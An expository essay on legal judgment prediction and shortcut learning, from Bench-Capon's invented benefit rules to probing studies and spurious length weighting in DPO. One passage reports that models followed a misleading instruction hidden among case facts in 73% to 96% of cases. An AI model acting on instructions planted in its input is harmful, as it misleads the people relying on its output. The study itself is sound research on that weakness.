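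Successful claims were more common overall, but learned base rates cannot fully explain why rejections were harder to predict. Valvoda and colleagues also looked at two articles for which rejections were more common. Article 8, on private and family life, had 796 rejected claims and 654 successful ones, and Article 13, on the right to an effective remedy, had 1,197 and 1,031. Rejections were still much harder to predict for both, and the simple models did not correctly identify a single rejection under Article 13. A model that recognized the article and predicted its more common result would have done better.

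The researchers' explanation is that successful claims resemble one another more than unsuccessful ones do. An applicant's lawyer argues that the new case is like earlier ones in which the court found a violation. If the court agrees, it applies the precedent. Otherwise, it often has to distinguish the precedent by identifying the particular fact that makes the new case different, and that fact varies from case to case.

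In *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, for example, the state placed children in foster care because their religious parents had caned them, and the parents complained of interference with their family life. The best simple models got this case wrong. An earlier case, *Shuruk v. Switzerland*, also involved religion, alleged violence in the home and a state's intervention in a family, and the court found a violation. *Süss v. Germany* had no religious element but was a closer match, because the state had acted to protect a child, as in *Wetjen*. It had denied a divorced father access to his daughter because of her parents' quarrels during his visits, and the court found no violation.

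A different design got it right. It estimates first whether the applicant would claim a breach of an article, and then whether the court would uphold such a claim:

P(rejected) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(upheld if claimed))

If the facts make a family-life claim 80% likely, and the court would uphold it with a probability of 40%, the chance of a rejected claim is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, the chance of a violation is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and the chance of no claim is 20%. This design raised the best score on rejected claims to 24.0 because claims are easy to predict from the topic of a case, and every claim that the court does not uphold is a rejection. Valvoda and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to the model learning any law.

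### GPT-5.4 on free-speech cases

These models output only a verdict. A large language model can also write a legal analysis, which lawyers can assess separately from the verdict. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They used recent complaints to the European court under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, and evaluated 22 of the 30 cases in their dataset.

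The court decides these cases in four steps. It first asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression. If so, the interference must have a basis in law, pursue one of the aims that Article 10 lists, such as public safety, and be necessary in a democratic society. An interference that fails any of these three requirements violates Article 10.

The researchers compared three prompts for GPT-5.4. The first was only an instruction to assess the facts by the court's standards. The second gave the four steps as a legal expert had written them. The third used the court's official guide to Article 10, and the model had to extract a strategy from the guide and then apply it. Three senior law students compared the model's analyses with the court's and rated how thoroughly the model carried out each step, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing.

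| Prompt | Average rating of the reasoning | Share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.95 | 0.82 |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 0.77 |
| Court's official guide | 4.22 | 0.77 |
| Always answering "violation" | – | 0.77 |

Expert guidance raised the ratings by half a point, while accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.77. That drop is one case out of 22 (17 correct verdicts instead of 18), so it isn't evidence that the guidance did harm. The 60 rated analyses averaged 4.27 when the verdict was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, and the correlation between rating and correctness was 0.08. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of legal reasoning, and that the model's accuracy reflects how common violations are.

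The first conclusion fits the figures, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The second goes further than the overall score supports, because a model can match the score of a constant answer without giving that answer every time. The score shows only that GPT-5.4 had no clear advantage over a rule that ignores the facts. Only five of the 22 cases were non-violations, which is very few for judging whether a model can recognize a justified restriction on speech. Also, under the fourth step of the expert prompt as printed, the model should predict a violation if the interference *can* be defended as necessary, which is the reverse of the law. If the researchers used that wording, it may have affected some verdicts.

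In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family had posted to him. He said they contained physiotherapy exercises for an injured ankle and material for a course in real-estate management. The court found no violation. It accepted that checking large numbers of loose printouts could overwhelm staff, and that printouts, unlike published books, had not gone through any review that might catch hidden messages.

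GPT-5.4 predicted a violation under all three prompts, mainly because the prison had not examined the contents of the withheld pages. That is a proper legal consideration, and the analyses cited facts to support it. But none of them cited the paragraph of the facts in which Turkey's Constitutional Court explained the burden of checking photocopies. The European court relied on that explanation. Raina and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the court's tacit understanding of what running a secure prison requires. The analysis they printed for the expert prompt also did not follow the reversed instruction, since it found the measure unnecessary and still predicted a violation.

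Across all the cases, the analyses cited between 81% and 86% of the supplied paragraphs that the court had cited, and they never cited a paragraph that did not exist. By this measure, GPT-5.4 picked out most of the facts that the judges considered relevant. However, it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the court's 13, which makes it easier to include the ones the court cited.

The facts came from the judgments, so they carry the hindsight that affects most research on court rulings. The prompts added more hindsight by listing the precedents that the court went on to cite. GPT-5.4 may also have memorized some results. The cases date from April 2025 onward and the model's training data run to the end of August 2025, so about half of the cases could be in the training data. In early experiments, models had memorized cases, especially famous ones.

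Models can score much higher when they remember the cases. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts and central legal question of 110 US Supreme Court cases that had divided the justices. The models' answers matched the Court's decisions 90.9% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% for always choosing the more common answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to recall, which seems right because forecasts of the Court's decisions made without knowing the outcome have reached only about 70% to 75%.

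### Weighing the differences between two cases

Made-up cases avoid the problem that a model may have memorized real ones. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of trade-secret disputes generated from a catalog of 26 factors, which are typical fact patterns that favor one side. The catalog comes from CATO, a 1990s system for teaching law students to argue from precedents. A program derived the correct answers from formal rules, so the scores did not depend on anyone's rating of an essay.

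In the worked example, Company A sues a former employee for taking its trade secrets. The employee knew the information was confidential, which favors the company. The company had no security measures and had waived its confidentiality agreement, and both facts favor the employee. In the precedent, Company B also had no security measures, and it lost.

The first task is to list the distinctions, which are differences that could make the precedent a poor guide. The only one here is the employee's knowledge. The waiver is also new, but it isn't a distinction because it favors the employee, who won in the precedent.

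The second task is to work out how much a distinction matters, using a chart that connects factors to broader legal concerns. The employee's knowledge bears on whether the defendant had notice of confidentiality. Company A can emphasize this difference because Company B had no evidence of notice. The employee could have downplayed it if Company B had had some other evidence of notice.

The third task is to apply this analysis to every difference between two cases and list only the significant ones, meaning those that a lawyer could emphasize and the other side could not downplay. For Company A, the answer is again the employee's knowledge. The test cases were harder, with four factors each. In one, the model gpt-oss-120b wrongly listed the fact that the two sides' products were identical. It missed that the plaintiff in the precedent could show the defendant used invasive techniques to get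 the information, which supported the same broader legal issue.

Every model got all 253 instances of the first task right. The five that write out intermediate steps before answering scored between 65% and 92% on the second task, but only between 11% and 34% on the third. A sixth, which does not, scored 30% on the second task and 0% on the third.

Some of the drop comes from the scoring, which counts an answer to the third task only if the whole list is right. Qwen3 was right on 79% of single distinctions. If a case has four distinctions and errors on them are independent, Qwen3 would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to its actual score of 34%. GPT-5 was right on 92% of single distinctions, so under the same assumptions it would get all four right about 72% of the time, but it scored only 23%. At least for GPT-5, combining the steps seems to have been difficult in itself.

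GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest model in this test, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. The models also received the factors, the chart and the rules, so the results measure how well they applied a method they had been given, not how well they can find the relevant facts in a case file or learn the weight of those facts from past rulings.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

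In a real case file, the factors are scattered through ordinary prose. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) examined whether language models form internal signals for these factors as they process a text. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Zhang and Ashley averaged the activations over a short passage and, without changing the language model, trained a separate, simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the averages whether the passage contained a given factor.

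The study used three small open models and thousands of short passages written by another language model. In one passage about missing security measures, a company kept its specifications on a shared drive without access controls. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217.

A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen passage with the factor above a randomly chosen passage without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For each of the 26 factors in each of the three models, the best probe scored at least 0.998.

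A classifier that used only words and pairs of neighboring words, without a language model, was also nearly perfect. The passages for different factors differ so much in vocabulary that a probe could succeed by detecting the wording without detecting the legal idea behind it. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and propose passages that change the legal facts while keeping the wording similar, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

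The smallest model shows why such passages are needed. The researchers split its activations into thousands of separate features and looked for the one that best predicted each factor. The same feature best predicted both the factor that competitors *could* learn the information by taking the product apart and the factor that the defendant *did* so. The feature may respond more to the general topic of reverse engineering than to the distinction a lawyer would draw.

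Better passages would still leave a gap between what a model contains and what it uses. Suppose that a network processes the case of the van driver and stores two numbers. The first, h, is 1 if the firm dismissed him without a hearing and 0 otherwise. The second, w, is 1 if the description contains "claimant failed to". The network then computes its score for a win as

score = 0 × h − 3 × w

A probe could read h perfectly, so the network contains the information about the hearing. But h has a weight of zero, so changing it would never change the verdict, and the model decides exactly as the phrase model does. Large language models probably hold a lot of unused information like this, because they learn by predicting text of every kind, and answering any one legal question takes only a little of what they encode about a passage.

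The opposite inference is safer, because the later stages that depend on a representation cannot use a feature if the representation contains no information about it. Santosh and colleagues relied on this idea when they designed a training method to remove distractions from the representation. But a discriminator's failure to find the information doesn't prove that it is gone, since a better discriminator might find it.

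As with counterfactual pairs, we can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it. Zhang and Ashley suggest suppressing or amplifying individual features, but leave this to future work. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) changed the input instead. It required seven open models to name the statute or precedent behind each verdict, and the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. It then replaced that authority with an unrelated one and kept the facts the same. The verdict changed in at most 22% of cases on a test about choosing the correct legal rule from a precedent, and in 30% to 77% of European human rights and US Supreme Court cases.

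A model is not always wrong to keep its verdict when given an irrelevant citation, since a good lawyer might also ignore the citation and reach the same result from the facts and the law they already knew. It is more worrying that the models followed a misleading instruction hidden among the facts in 73% to 96% of cases. Such an instruction has no legal weight, yet it changed the models' behavior more reliably than the authority they cited.

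Editing a decisive fact gives a more direct test. *PROSE* (2026), which addresses a bias toward guilty verdicts in legal judgment prediction, produces such edits for criminal cases by having a language model rewrite the facts so that the charge no longer holds, changing as little else as possible. If the model adds self-defense, for instance, the new facts must fit the people in the original case and who attacked whom and when. The new text must not contain giveaways such as "not guilty". The same model then reviews each rewrite and corrects failures in up to two rounds. It could approve its own legal mistakes, so a lawyer would still need to check that the new facts defeat the charge.

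## Can a model be right 99% of the time and still miss the rule?

With real judgments, nobody has a complete list of the considerations behind the verdicts to check a model against. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a rule themselves, using it to label invented cases, and training a model on those cases. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, did this with a fictional welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant has to meet all six conditions:

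1. The claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

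The sixth condition is odd as policy, but it tests whether a network can learn that the effect of one fact depends on another. The rule uses twelve inputs, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether they would confuse the networks. Half of the 2,400 training cases were eligible. The 1,200 refused claims were divided into six equal groups, each designed to fail a different condition, with the other details filled in at random.

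He trained three small neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of computing units between the inputs and the output). On 2,000 new cases from the same program, they got 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% right.

Bench-Capon then tested individual conditions. He took claimants who met every condition except possibly the age requirement, and varied their age from 0 to 100. The output should have switched from 0 (refuse) to 1 (grant) at 60 for women and 65 for men. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 even at very low ages, so a ten-year-old who met the other conditions would have received a pensioners' benefit. The three-layer network, which had the lowest overall score, did respond to age, but it granted the benefit far too early and with a gap of 15 years between men and women instead of five. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

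### Why two missing conditions cost so little

The networks could ignore two conditions because a claim that fails one condition usually fails another as well. Suppose a network applies every condition except age and distance. Assume also, as Bench-Capon did, that a claim with random details fails any given condition half the time. The network then handles the 2,400 cases as follows:

- It correctly grants all 1,200 eligible claims.
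- It correctly refuses the 800 claims designed to fail one of the four conditions it knows.
- The other 400 claims fail on age or distance by design. Half of them also happen to fail the first condition the network knows, so it refuses those 200. Half of the remaining 200 fail the second, which leaves 100. The third and fourth conditions reduce this to 50 and then 25.

The network wrongly grants only 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 claims, so it is right in 2,375 of 2,400 cases, or 98.96%. By the same arithmetic, a network that had learned only three conditions would score about 97%, and one that had learned only two would score 92%.

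Such a network relies entirely on proper reasons, unlike the phrase model from the first section. For example, a claimant with too much capital is in fact ineligible. But the network has learned only part of the rule, and ordinary test cases rarely depend on the rest.

Different programs can miss different parts of a rule. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) reviews later uses of the same invented benefit. One program produced a highly accurate set of rules that did not mention contributions. Another did better when an expert supplied arguments about the cases it got wrong, which is a form of training on stated reasons.

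### Claims that fail only one condition

In Bench-Capon's second test, every refused claim failed exactly one condition, so a network could no longer refuse it because of some other defect. The three networks' scores fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

He then trained new networks on 1,200 eligible claims and 1,200 refused claims of this kind. The three-layer network never got much above 80%. The other two scored about 98% on the single-failure test and still 99% on the ordinary one. Their rules also improved, and in the age test the output now rose with age. It granted the benefit to women from 45 and men from 50, so the five-year gap between the sexes was correct, but both ages were 15 years too low.

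Such a large error has little effect on the score. If ages are spread evenly from zero, a network with these thresholds wrongly grants about a quarter of the claims that fail on age. Claims that fail on age make up a twelfth of the test set if half the set is eligible, so the error lowers the score by about two percentage points. It would probably lower the score more among real claimants, since a 55-year-old is much more likely to apply than a five-year-old.

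Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and ran each version 50 times. They also turned Bench-Capon's checks into a general test with three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge to build test cases in which one chosen part of the rule decides the outcome.
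3. Measure how well the model does on those cases.

They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time. The table gives their one-layer network's average accuracy in percent. In the "ordinary" training sets, refused claims may fail several conditions, as in Bench-Capon's first experiment. The last two columns give the accuracy when only age and sex, or only distance and patient type, decide the outcome.

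| Training cases | Training claims that fail on age alone | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | about 1 | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | about 29 | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 200 | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 single-failure | about 4,170 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

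The estimates for the ordinary sets in the second column come from the ranges the researchers used for each input. A claim with random details has a 6/32 chance of meeting the contributions condition, 1/2 for marriage, 1/2 for absence, 3/10 for capital and 1/2 for distance. Multiplying these gives about a 0.7% chance of meeting all five. Of the 200 claims designed to fail on age in the smaller ordinary set, only one or two would meet every other condition, so age made the difference in hardly any of the 2,400 cases used to train the network.

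This explains why more data of the same kind helped so little. Training on twenty times as many ordinary cases raised the score on the age condition by eight points, and even then none of the three networks exceeded 67% on either condition. Replacing the refused claims with claims that each failed only one condition raised the one-layer network's age score by 34 points without adding any cases.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this. A developer comparing the two networks trained on 2,400 cases would choose the one that scored 99.0% over the one that scored 96.1%, but the higher-scoring network had learned almost nothing about age or distance. Even a score of 99.8% is weak evidence that a network has learned the rule. With these ranges, random claims fail the contributions and capital conditions more than half the time, so a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other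 two would also score 99.8%, making only about six errors in 2,400 cases.

The single-failure test suggests that the networks had trouble with the other conditions too. A network that ignored age and distance but applied the other four conditions perfectly would score 83% on this test. The network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases scored 72%, so it must also have wrongly granted many claims that failed one of those four.

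Small networks can learn the two difficult conditions. In a simplified version of the benefit with only those conditions, networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases scored 98% or more on both. With only two conditions, a claim that fails one often meets the other, so even random data contain many informative cases. But the simplified version also removed the irrelevant inputs, so the improvement may have more than one cause.

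### A real rule from Dutch law

Steging and colleagues also tried a rule from the Dutch civil code. Someone who commits an unlawful act must repair the resulting damage if the act is imputable to them. It is imputable if it results from their fault, or from a cause for which they are answerable by law or common opinion. Another article removes the duty when the violated norm is not meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

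The researchers reduced the rule to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 cases. A duty to repair exists in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 examples, enough to cover the possible cases several times over, were almost perfect on every test. Networks trained on 500 examples still scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test, but only 91% to 94% on 128 cases in which imputability alone decided the outcome. Always answering "duty" would score 87.5% on those cases, because the act is imputable in 112 of the 128.

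The paper's two sets of figures for the three-layer network are inconsistent about how many cases it got wrong. Its average output on the 16 non-imputable cases is 0.875, and Steging and colleagues conclude that it got 87.5% of them wrong, or 14 out of 16. Its accuracy on the whole test would then be 89.1%, but the average they report over 50 runs is 91.45%, or about 11 errors. For a similar test of unlawfulness, the average output implies one error on 56 lawful acts, while the reported accuracy implies about 12.

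The output figures exactly match what single runs with 14 errors out of 16 and one out of 56 would produce, so the accuracies are probably the better guide. Going by the accuracies, the network wrongly imposed a duty in about two-thirds of the non-imputable cases and a fifth of the lawful ones. The claim that the networks "largely ignored" imputability is therefore a little too strong, and they learned unlawfulness less well than the output figures suggest.

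Informative cases were scarce here too, since only 16 of the 912 possible cases without a duty fail on imputability alone. Half of the 500 training examples had no duty, so on average about four would have shown that imputability can decide a case by itself. Getting every such case wrong would lower accuracy on the ordinary test by less than one percentage point.

### Choosing the borderline cases

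A borderline case here is one whose verdict would change if a single consideration changed. Bench-Capon concluded that networks are more likely to learn a condition correctly when such cases make up more of the training data. But someone has to know or suspect that a condition exists before they can collect cases whose verdicts depend on it.

In Bench-Capon's experiment, the networks' internal weights did not show which conditions the networks had missed. For example, nothing in the weights suggested that sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant inputs. He could see that the networks had missed two of the six conditions only because he had written all six himself.

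Newer tools for explaining a model's output do not remove this difficulty. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied two of them, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP revealed some of the gaps in a network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, since patient type was not among the important inputs. After training on 50,000 ordinary cases, the network had both distance and patient type ranked as important inputs, but it combined them incorrectly and was right only 64% of the time when they decided the outcome.

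People often know part of a rule without knowing all of it, and the method can still help them. It would be circular if it required knowing the whole rule, because anyone who knew that could program it directly without a network. A benefits lawyer, for example, may know that age matters but not how strictly officials apply the threshold, and can then collect pairs of claims that differ only in age.

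How well a model learns from ordinary data also depends on the rule. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated artificial cases about the right to a fair trial from a model of the law designed by legal experts. A violation required all five issues to be satisfied, and these depended on 32 factors. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, a network trained on 5,000 ordinary cases scored 99.5 overall, but 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complicated issues. Training on cases that failed only one issue raised those scores to 98.3 and 99.1.

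In that experiment, adding ordinary cases also improved how the network handled the individual issues. Choosing the cases helped most when there were few of them, as is usual in law. It also helped when some facts were missing, and when the researchers reversed fewer than about 30% of the facts at random.

### Do real disputes resemble the easy data or the hard data?

Bench-Capon suggested that real case records would resemble his single-failure training data, from which the networks learned better rules, more than his other training data. People usually claim a benefit only if they think they have some chance of getting it, so refused claimants should tend to fail one or two conditions, and by a small margin. He did not consider this argument conclusive, because it assumes that claimants understand the conditions.

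In their work on explanation tools, Steging and colleagues call the ordinary data the most realistic because they controlled very little of the distribution. This is a weak reason, because leaving details to chance does not make them realistic. Drawing ages evenly from 0 to 100 produces many children claiming a pensioners' benefit, and no benefits office receives claims like that.

Even so, real records may be less helpful than the single-failure data, in which each condition accounts for exactly a sixth of the refusals. An office might refuse hundreds of people for having too much capital and almost nobody for being too young, because people generally know the pension age and don't apply before reaching it. A network trained on those records could ignore age and lose almost no accuracy. Its failure to learn the age condition would show only if people below pension age began to apply, for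 instance after a misleading advertisement.

Court records can also mix the two kinds of case. In the European human rights collection that Santosh, Xu and colleagues used, most of the "non-violation" training cases were inadmissible. A case rejected on formal grounds shows very little about where the court draws the line between a justified restriction and a violation, so the collection has fewer useful cases for learning that line than its size suggests.

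In real law, judges also weigh considerations against each other, and the meaning of a legal term may be unsettled. Bench-Capon ran similar experiments with blurred conditions instead of sharp ones and got broadly the same results, but all these artificial rules were still much simpler than most bodies of case law.

### Language models and missing rules

Language models have a lot of prior knowledge and can work from examples in a prompt without further training. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, tested one in a small pilot with an invented setting, where several organizations apply the same published rule but keep private records of exceptions to it. Given the rule and one organization's records, the model decided new cases as accurately as O'Hare's own learning system. But when given the same request twice, it produced different statements of the rule. Although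 the pilot used only one random draw of the data, it shows that a model can decide cases accurately without giving a consistent account of the rule.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) provides a closer parallel to Bench-Capon's missing conditions. Models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote the rules of a game as a program, which a separate planning program used to choose its moves. The usual check accepts the rules program if it correctly reproduces every move in a sample of randomly played games. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

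If each random game has a 2.5% chance of triggering the tiebreak, a sample of N games has a (1 − 0.025)ᴺ chance of never triggering it, which is about 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. A program without the tiebreak could therefore pass the check with 100% accuracy. Such a program was also right about more than 98% of the positions that came up during planning. But a player relying on rules without the tiebreak won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the full rules.

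The models included the tiebreak when the written rules described it, but they did not infer it from examples, even borderline ones chosen to show it. Bench-Capon's networks learned from hundreds of single-failure cases by adjusting their weights, whereas the GPT-5.4 models only read examples in a prompt. Newer models may be better at inferring the tiebreak.

Language models can also give correct verdicts without relying on a rule they are given. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested whether five models used the regulation they received when judging compliance in 20 domains. It reports that many correct verdicts stayed the same when the researchers deleted the regulation, replaced it with another or reversed its meaning. The models responded much more to a change of rule in cases where the rule determined the outcome. Like Bench-Capon's ordinary test, a benchmark with few such cases lets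 a model score well without applying the rule.

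## Why does training use a surface regularity when the reason is also available?

Bench-Capon's networks overlooked age and distance because few training cases depended on them. But a model can rely on a surface regularity even when many cases depend on the reason. The regularity may improve the model's accuracy, or it may be easier to learn than the reason. Sometimes both fit the data equally well, and chance details of training determine which one the model uses.

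### When surface features add accuracy

Suppose a model has to work out from a vague case description whether an employer held a hearing. Its reading of this reason points to the correct verdict in 90% of cases. Two surface features, a phrase and the length of the description, each point to the correct verdict in 80%. Assume that wins and losses are equally common and that, for any given verdict, the three kinds of evidence go wrong independently. The most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, then choose the verdict with the larger total:

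- the reason: ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20
- each surface feature: ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

When the two surface features disagree with each other, they cancel out and the reason decides. When they agree, their combined weight of 2.77 outvotes the reason. In 1,000 typical cases, this gives:

| Reading of the reason | Surface features | Cases | Verdict from the reason alone | Verdict from all three |
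|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | both right | 576 | right | right |
| right | one right | 288 | right | right |
| right | both wrong | 36 | right | wrong |
| wrong | both right | 64 | wrong | right |
| wrong | one right | 32 | wrong | wrong |
| wrong | both wrong | 4 | wrong | wrong |

Using the surface features corrects 64 mistakes and introduces 36, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8%. On the 40 cases where both surface features are wrong, accuracy falls from 90% to zero. Those cases are only 4% of the total, so the model that uses the surface features scores higher on held-out data.

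The example depends on the model reading the reason imperfectly. If its reading always gave the correct verdict, the phrase and the length would add nothing. The surface features must also make separate errors. If they were always wrong in the same cases, the second would be redundant, and the two would not have the joint weight of 1.39 that lets them outweigh the reason.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the most accurate model for those photographs had to use the ink. The ink would be missing in real use, where the network is supposed to help the doctor decide.

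Removing a regularity of this type can make a model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) discusses two methods that made reward models less sensitive to the length of an answer. Both lowered the models' overall accuracy at matching people's preferences and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Longer answers sometimes contain more useful information, so a model that ignores length can lose evidence about which answer is better.

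### Features that are easy to extract

Some models rely on a surface feature more than accuracy justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a "core" feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that matched it no more often. They made the shortcut more available by increasing its numerical scale in the input.

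The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier relied somewhat on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more each network relied on it. When both features were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favored the shortcut even though it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it, and deeper networks showed more of it. An image network showed the same bias on pictures of a colored circle and a colored square, favoring the larger shape even though the smaller one's color predicted the label better.

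Training favors a surface regularity partly because learning an easy feature shrinks the corrections that would teach the model a harder one. With the usual penalty for errors, the size of each correction is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. At the start, that probability is about 0.5. If an easy feature soon brings it down to 0.02 in most cases, the corrections in those cases are 25 times smaller, and the model learns a harder feature very slowly. Cases where the easy feature misleads still produce large corrections, so the model is most likely to miss the harder feature when such cases are rare. Hermann and colleagues cite Pezeshki and coauthors' 2021 analysis of a similar effect, in which training captured some predictive features but not others.

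The stars-and-moons demonstration had no misleading cases, because position always predicted the label. The network also had a separate weight for every pixel, which made position easy to detect, but it would have had to learn a shape separately for each place the shape could appear. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

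More recent work suggests that networks don't simply learn the easiest feature first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a surface label became more available as its correlation with the true label increased, so availability and predictive value are not fully separate. In a set of bird pictures, a network learned one surface label faster than the true label and another more slowly, so early learning speed does not reveal every shortcut. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that networks encoded the surface feature mostly in their earlier layers and lost the core feature in their later ones, so a network can extract the relevant information and then discard it before producing its output.

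### Many models fit the same data

Ease of learning does not always determine whether a model learns the reason or the surface regularity. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), researchers trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test.

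The researchers then used a stress test called HANS, in which sentences share words but differ in meaning. For example, "the landlord was sued by the tenant" does not imply "the landlord sued the tenant". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that some of the 100 models did fairly well on such pairs by using sentence structure, while others failed badly because they treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. The 2023 paper could distinguish the two groups by comparing the models' internal representations of ordinary examples, on which their scores were almost identical.

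D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good held-out performance. They found this problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, where changing only the random seed changed how models did on stress tests. If a shortcut were necessary for the best accuracy, every training run should learn it, so when only some runs do, models can be equally accurate without it.

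When the reason is also available, developers may be able to remove the shortcut without losing accuracy. Consistent with this, Santosh and colleagues' human rights model scored slightly higher when trained without the paragraph numbers it had depended on. The skin-lesion network, however, would probably lose accuracy on its original photographs if the ink were removed from them.

### How preference training gives weight to surface features

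Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive how much weight a model gives a surface feature when it learns from choices between two answers. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. In their simplified version, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features.

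For each pair, let c be the preferred answer's lead in quality and s its lead in a surface feature such as length. Either can be negative. Training adds weights w_c and w_s to these features, and the model's probability for the person's actual choice is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w_c·c + w_s·s)))

where β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The correction to w_s from each pair is proportional to (1 − P)·s. At the start, P is 0.5 for every pair, so the average correction depends only on the average of s. If preferred answers tend to be longer, length gains weight from the first step.

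Training settles when the corrections average out to zero. For small gaps in score, a straight line is a good approximation to the probability curve, and the weights then satisfy two equations, where E means the average over all pairs:

w_c·E[c²] + w_s·E[cs] = (2/β)·E[c]

w_c·E[cs] + w_s·E[s²] = (2/β)·E[s]

Solving them for the surface weight gives

w_s = (2/β) · (E[s] − k·E[c]) / (E[s²] − k·E[cs]), with k = E[cs]/E[c²]

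The weight w_s therefore depends on the surface feature's average lead among preferred answers, E[s], and on its correlation with quality, through E[cs]. It is nonzero unless the two effects cancel. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not change this, because the averages stay the same.

Suppose E[c] = 0.20, E[s] = 0.16, E[cs] = 0.5, E[c²] = E[s²] = 1 and β = 2. Then w_c is 0.16 and w_s is 0.08, so length gets half as much weight as quality. The numerator of the formula for w_s is the part of length's average lead that quality does not account for. If that lead were 0.10, the amount predicted by length's correlation with quality (0.5 × 0.20), w_s would be zero. So correlation with quality alone is not enough to give length any weight. The researchers' blog post, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, claims more than the formula supports: that surface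 features get a high weight whenever they correlate strongly with true value.

The formula also shows why balancing the data can backfire. If developers selected pairs so that preferred answers were no longer than rejected ones on average, but left the other averages unchanged, w_s would be −0.13, and the model would penalize length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes a way to cancel the average lead but acknowledges that this does not remove the effect of the correlation.

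### Training on tied pairs

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in surface features, and choosing the "preferred" answer at random. A model that gives weight to length will predict a winner in these pairs but be wrong half the time. If its scores for the two answers differ by 1, the average penalty is 0.81, compared with the minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal. Since the answers are equally good, the model can equalize their scores only by reducing the weight on surface features.

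Ties increase E[s²] relative to the other averages in the equations. If a quarter of the training pairs in the example were ties that differed in length twice as much as ordinary pairs, w_s would fall from 0.08 to 0.03 and w_c would rise from 0.16 to 0.19.

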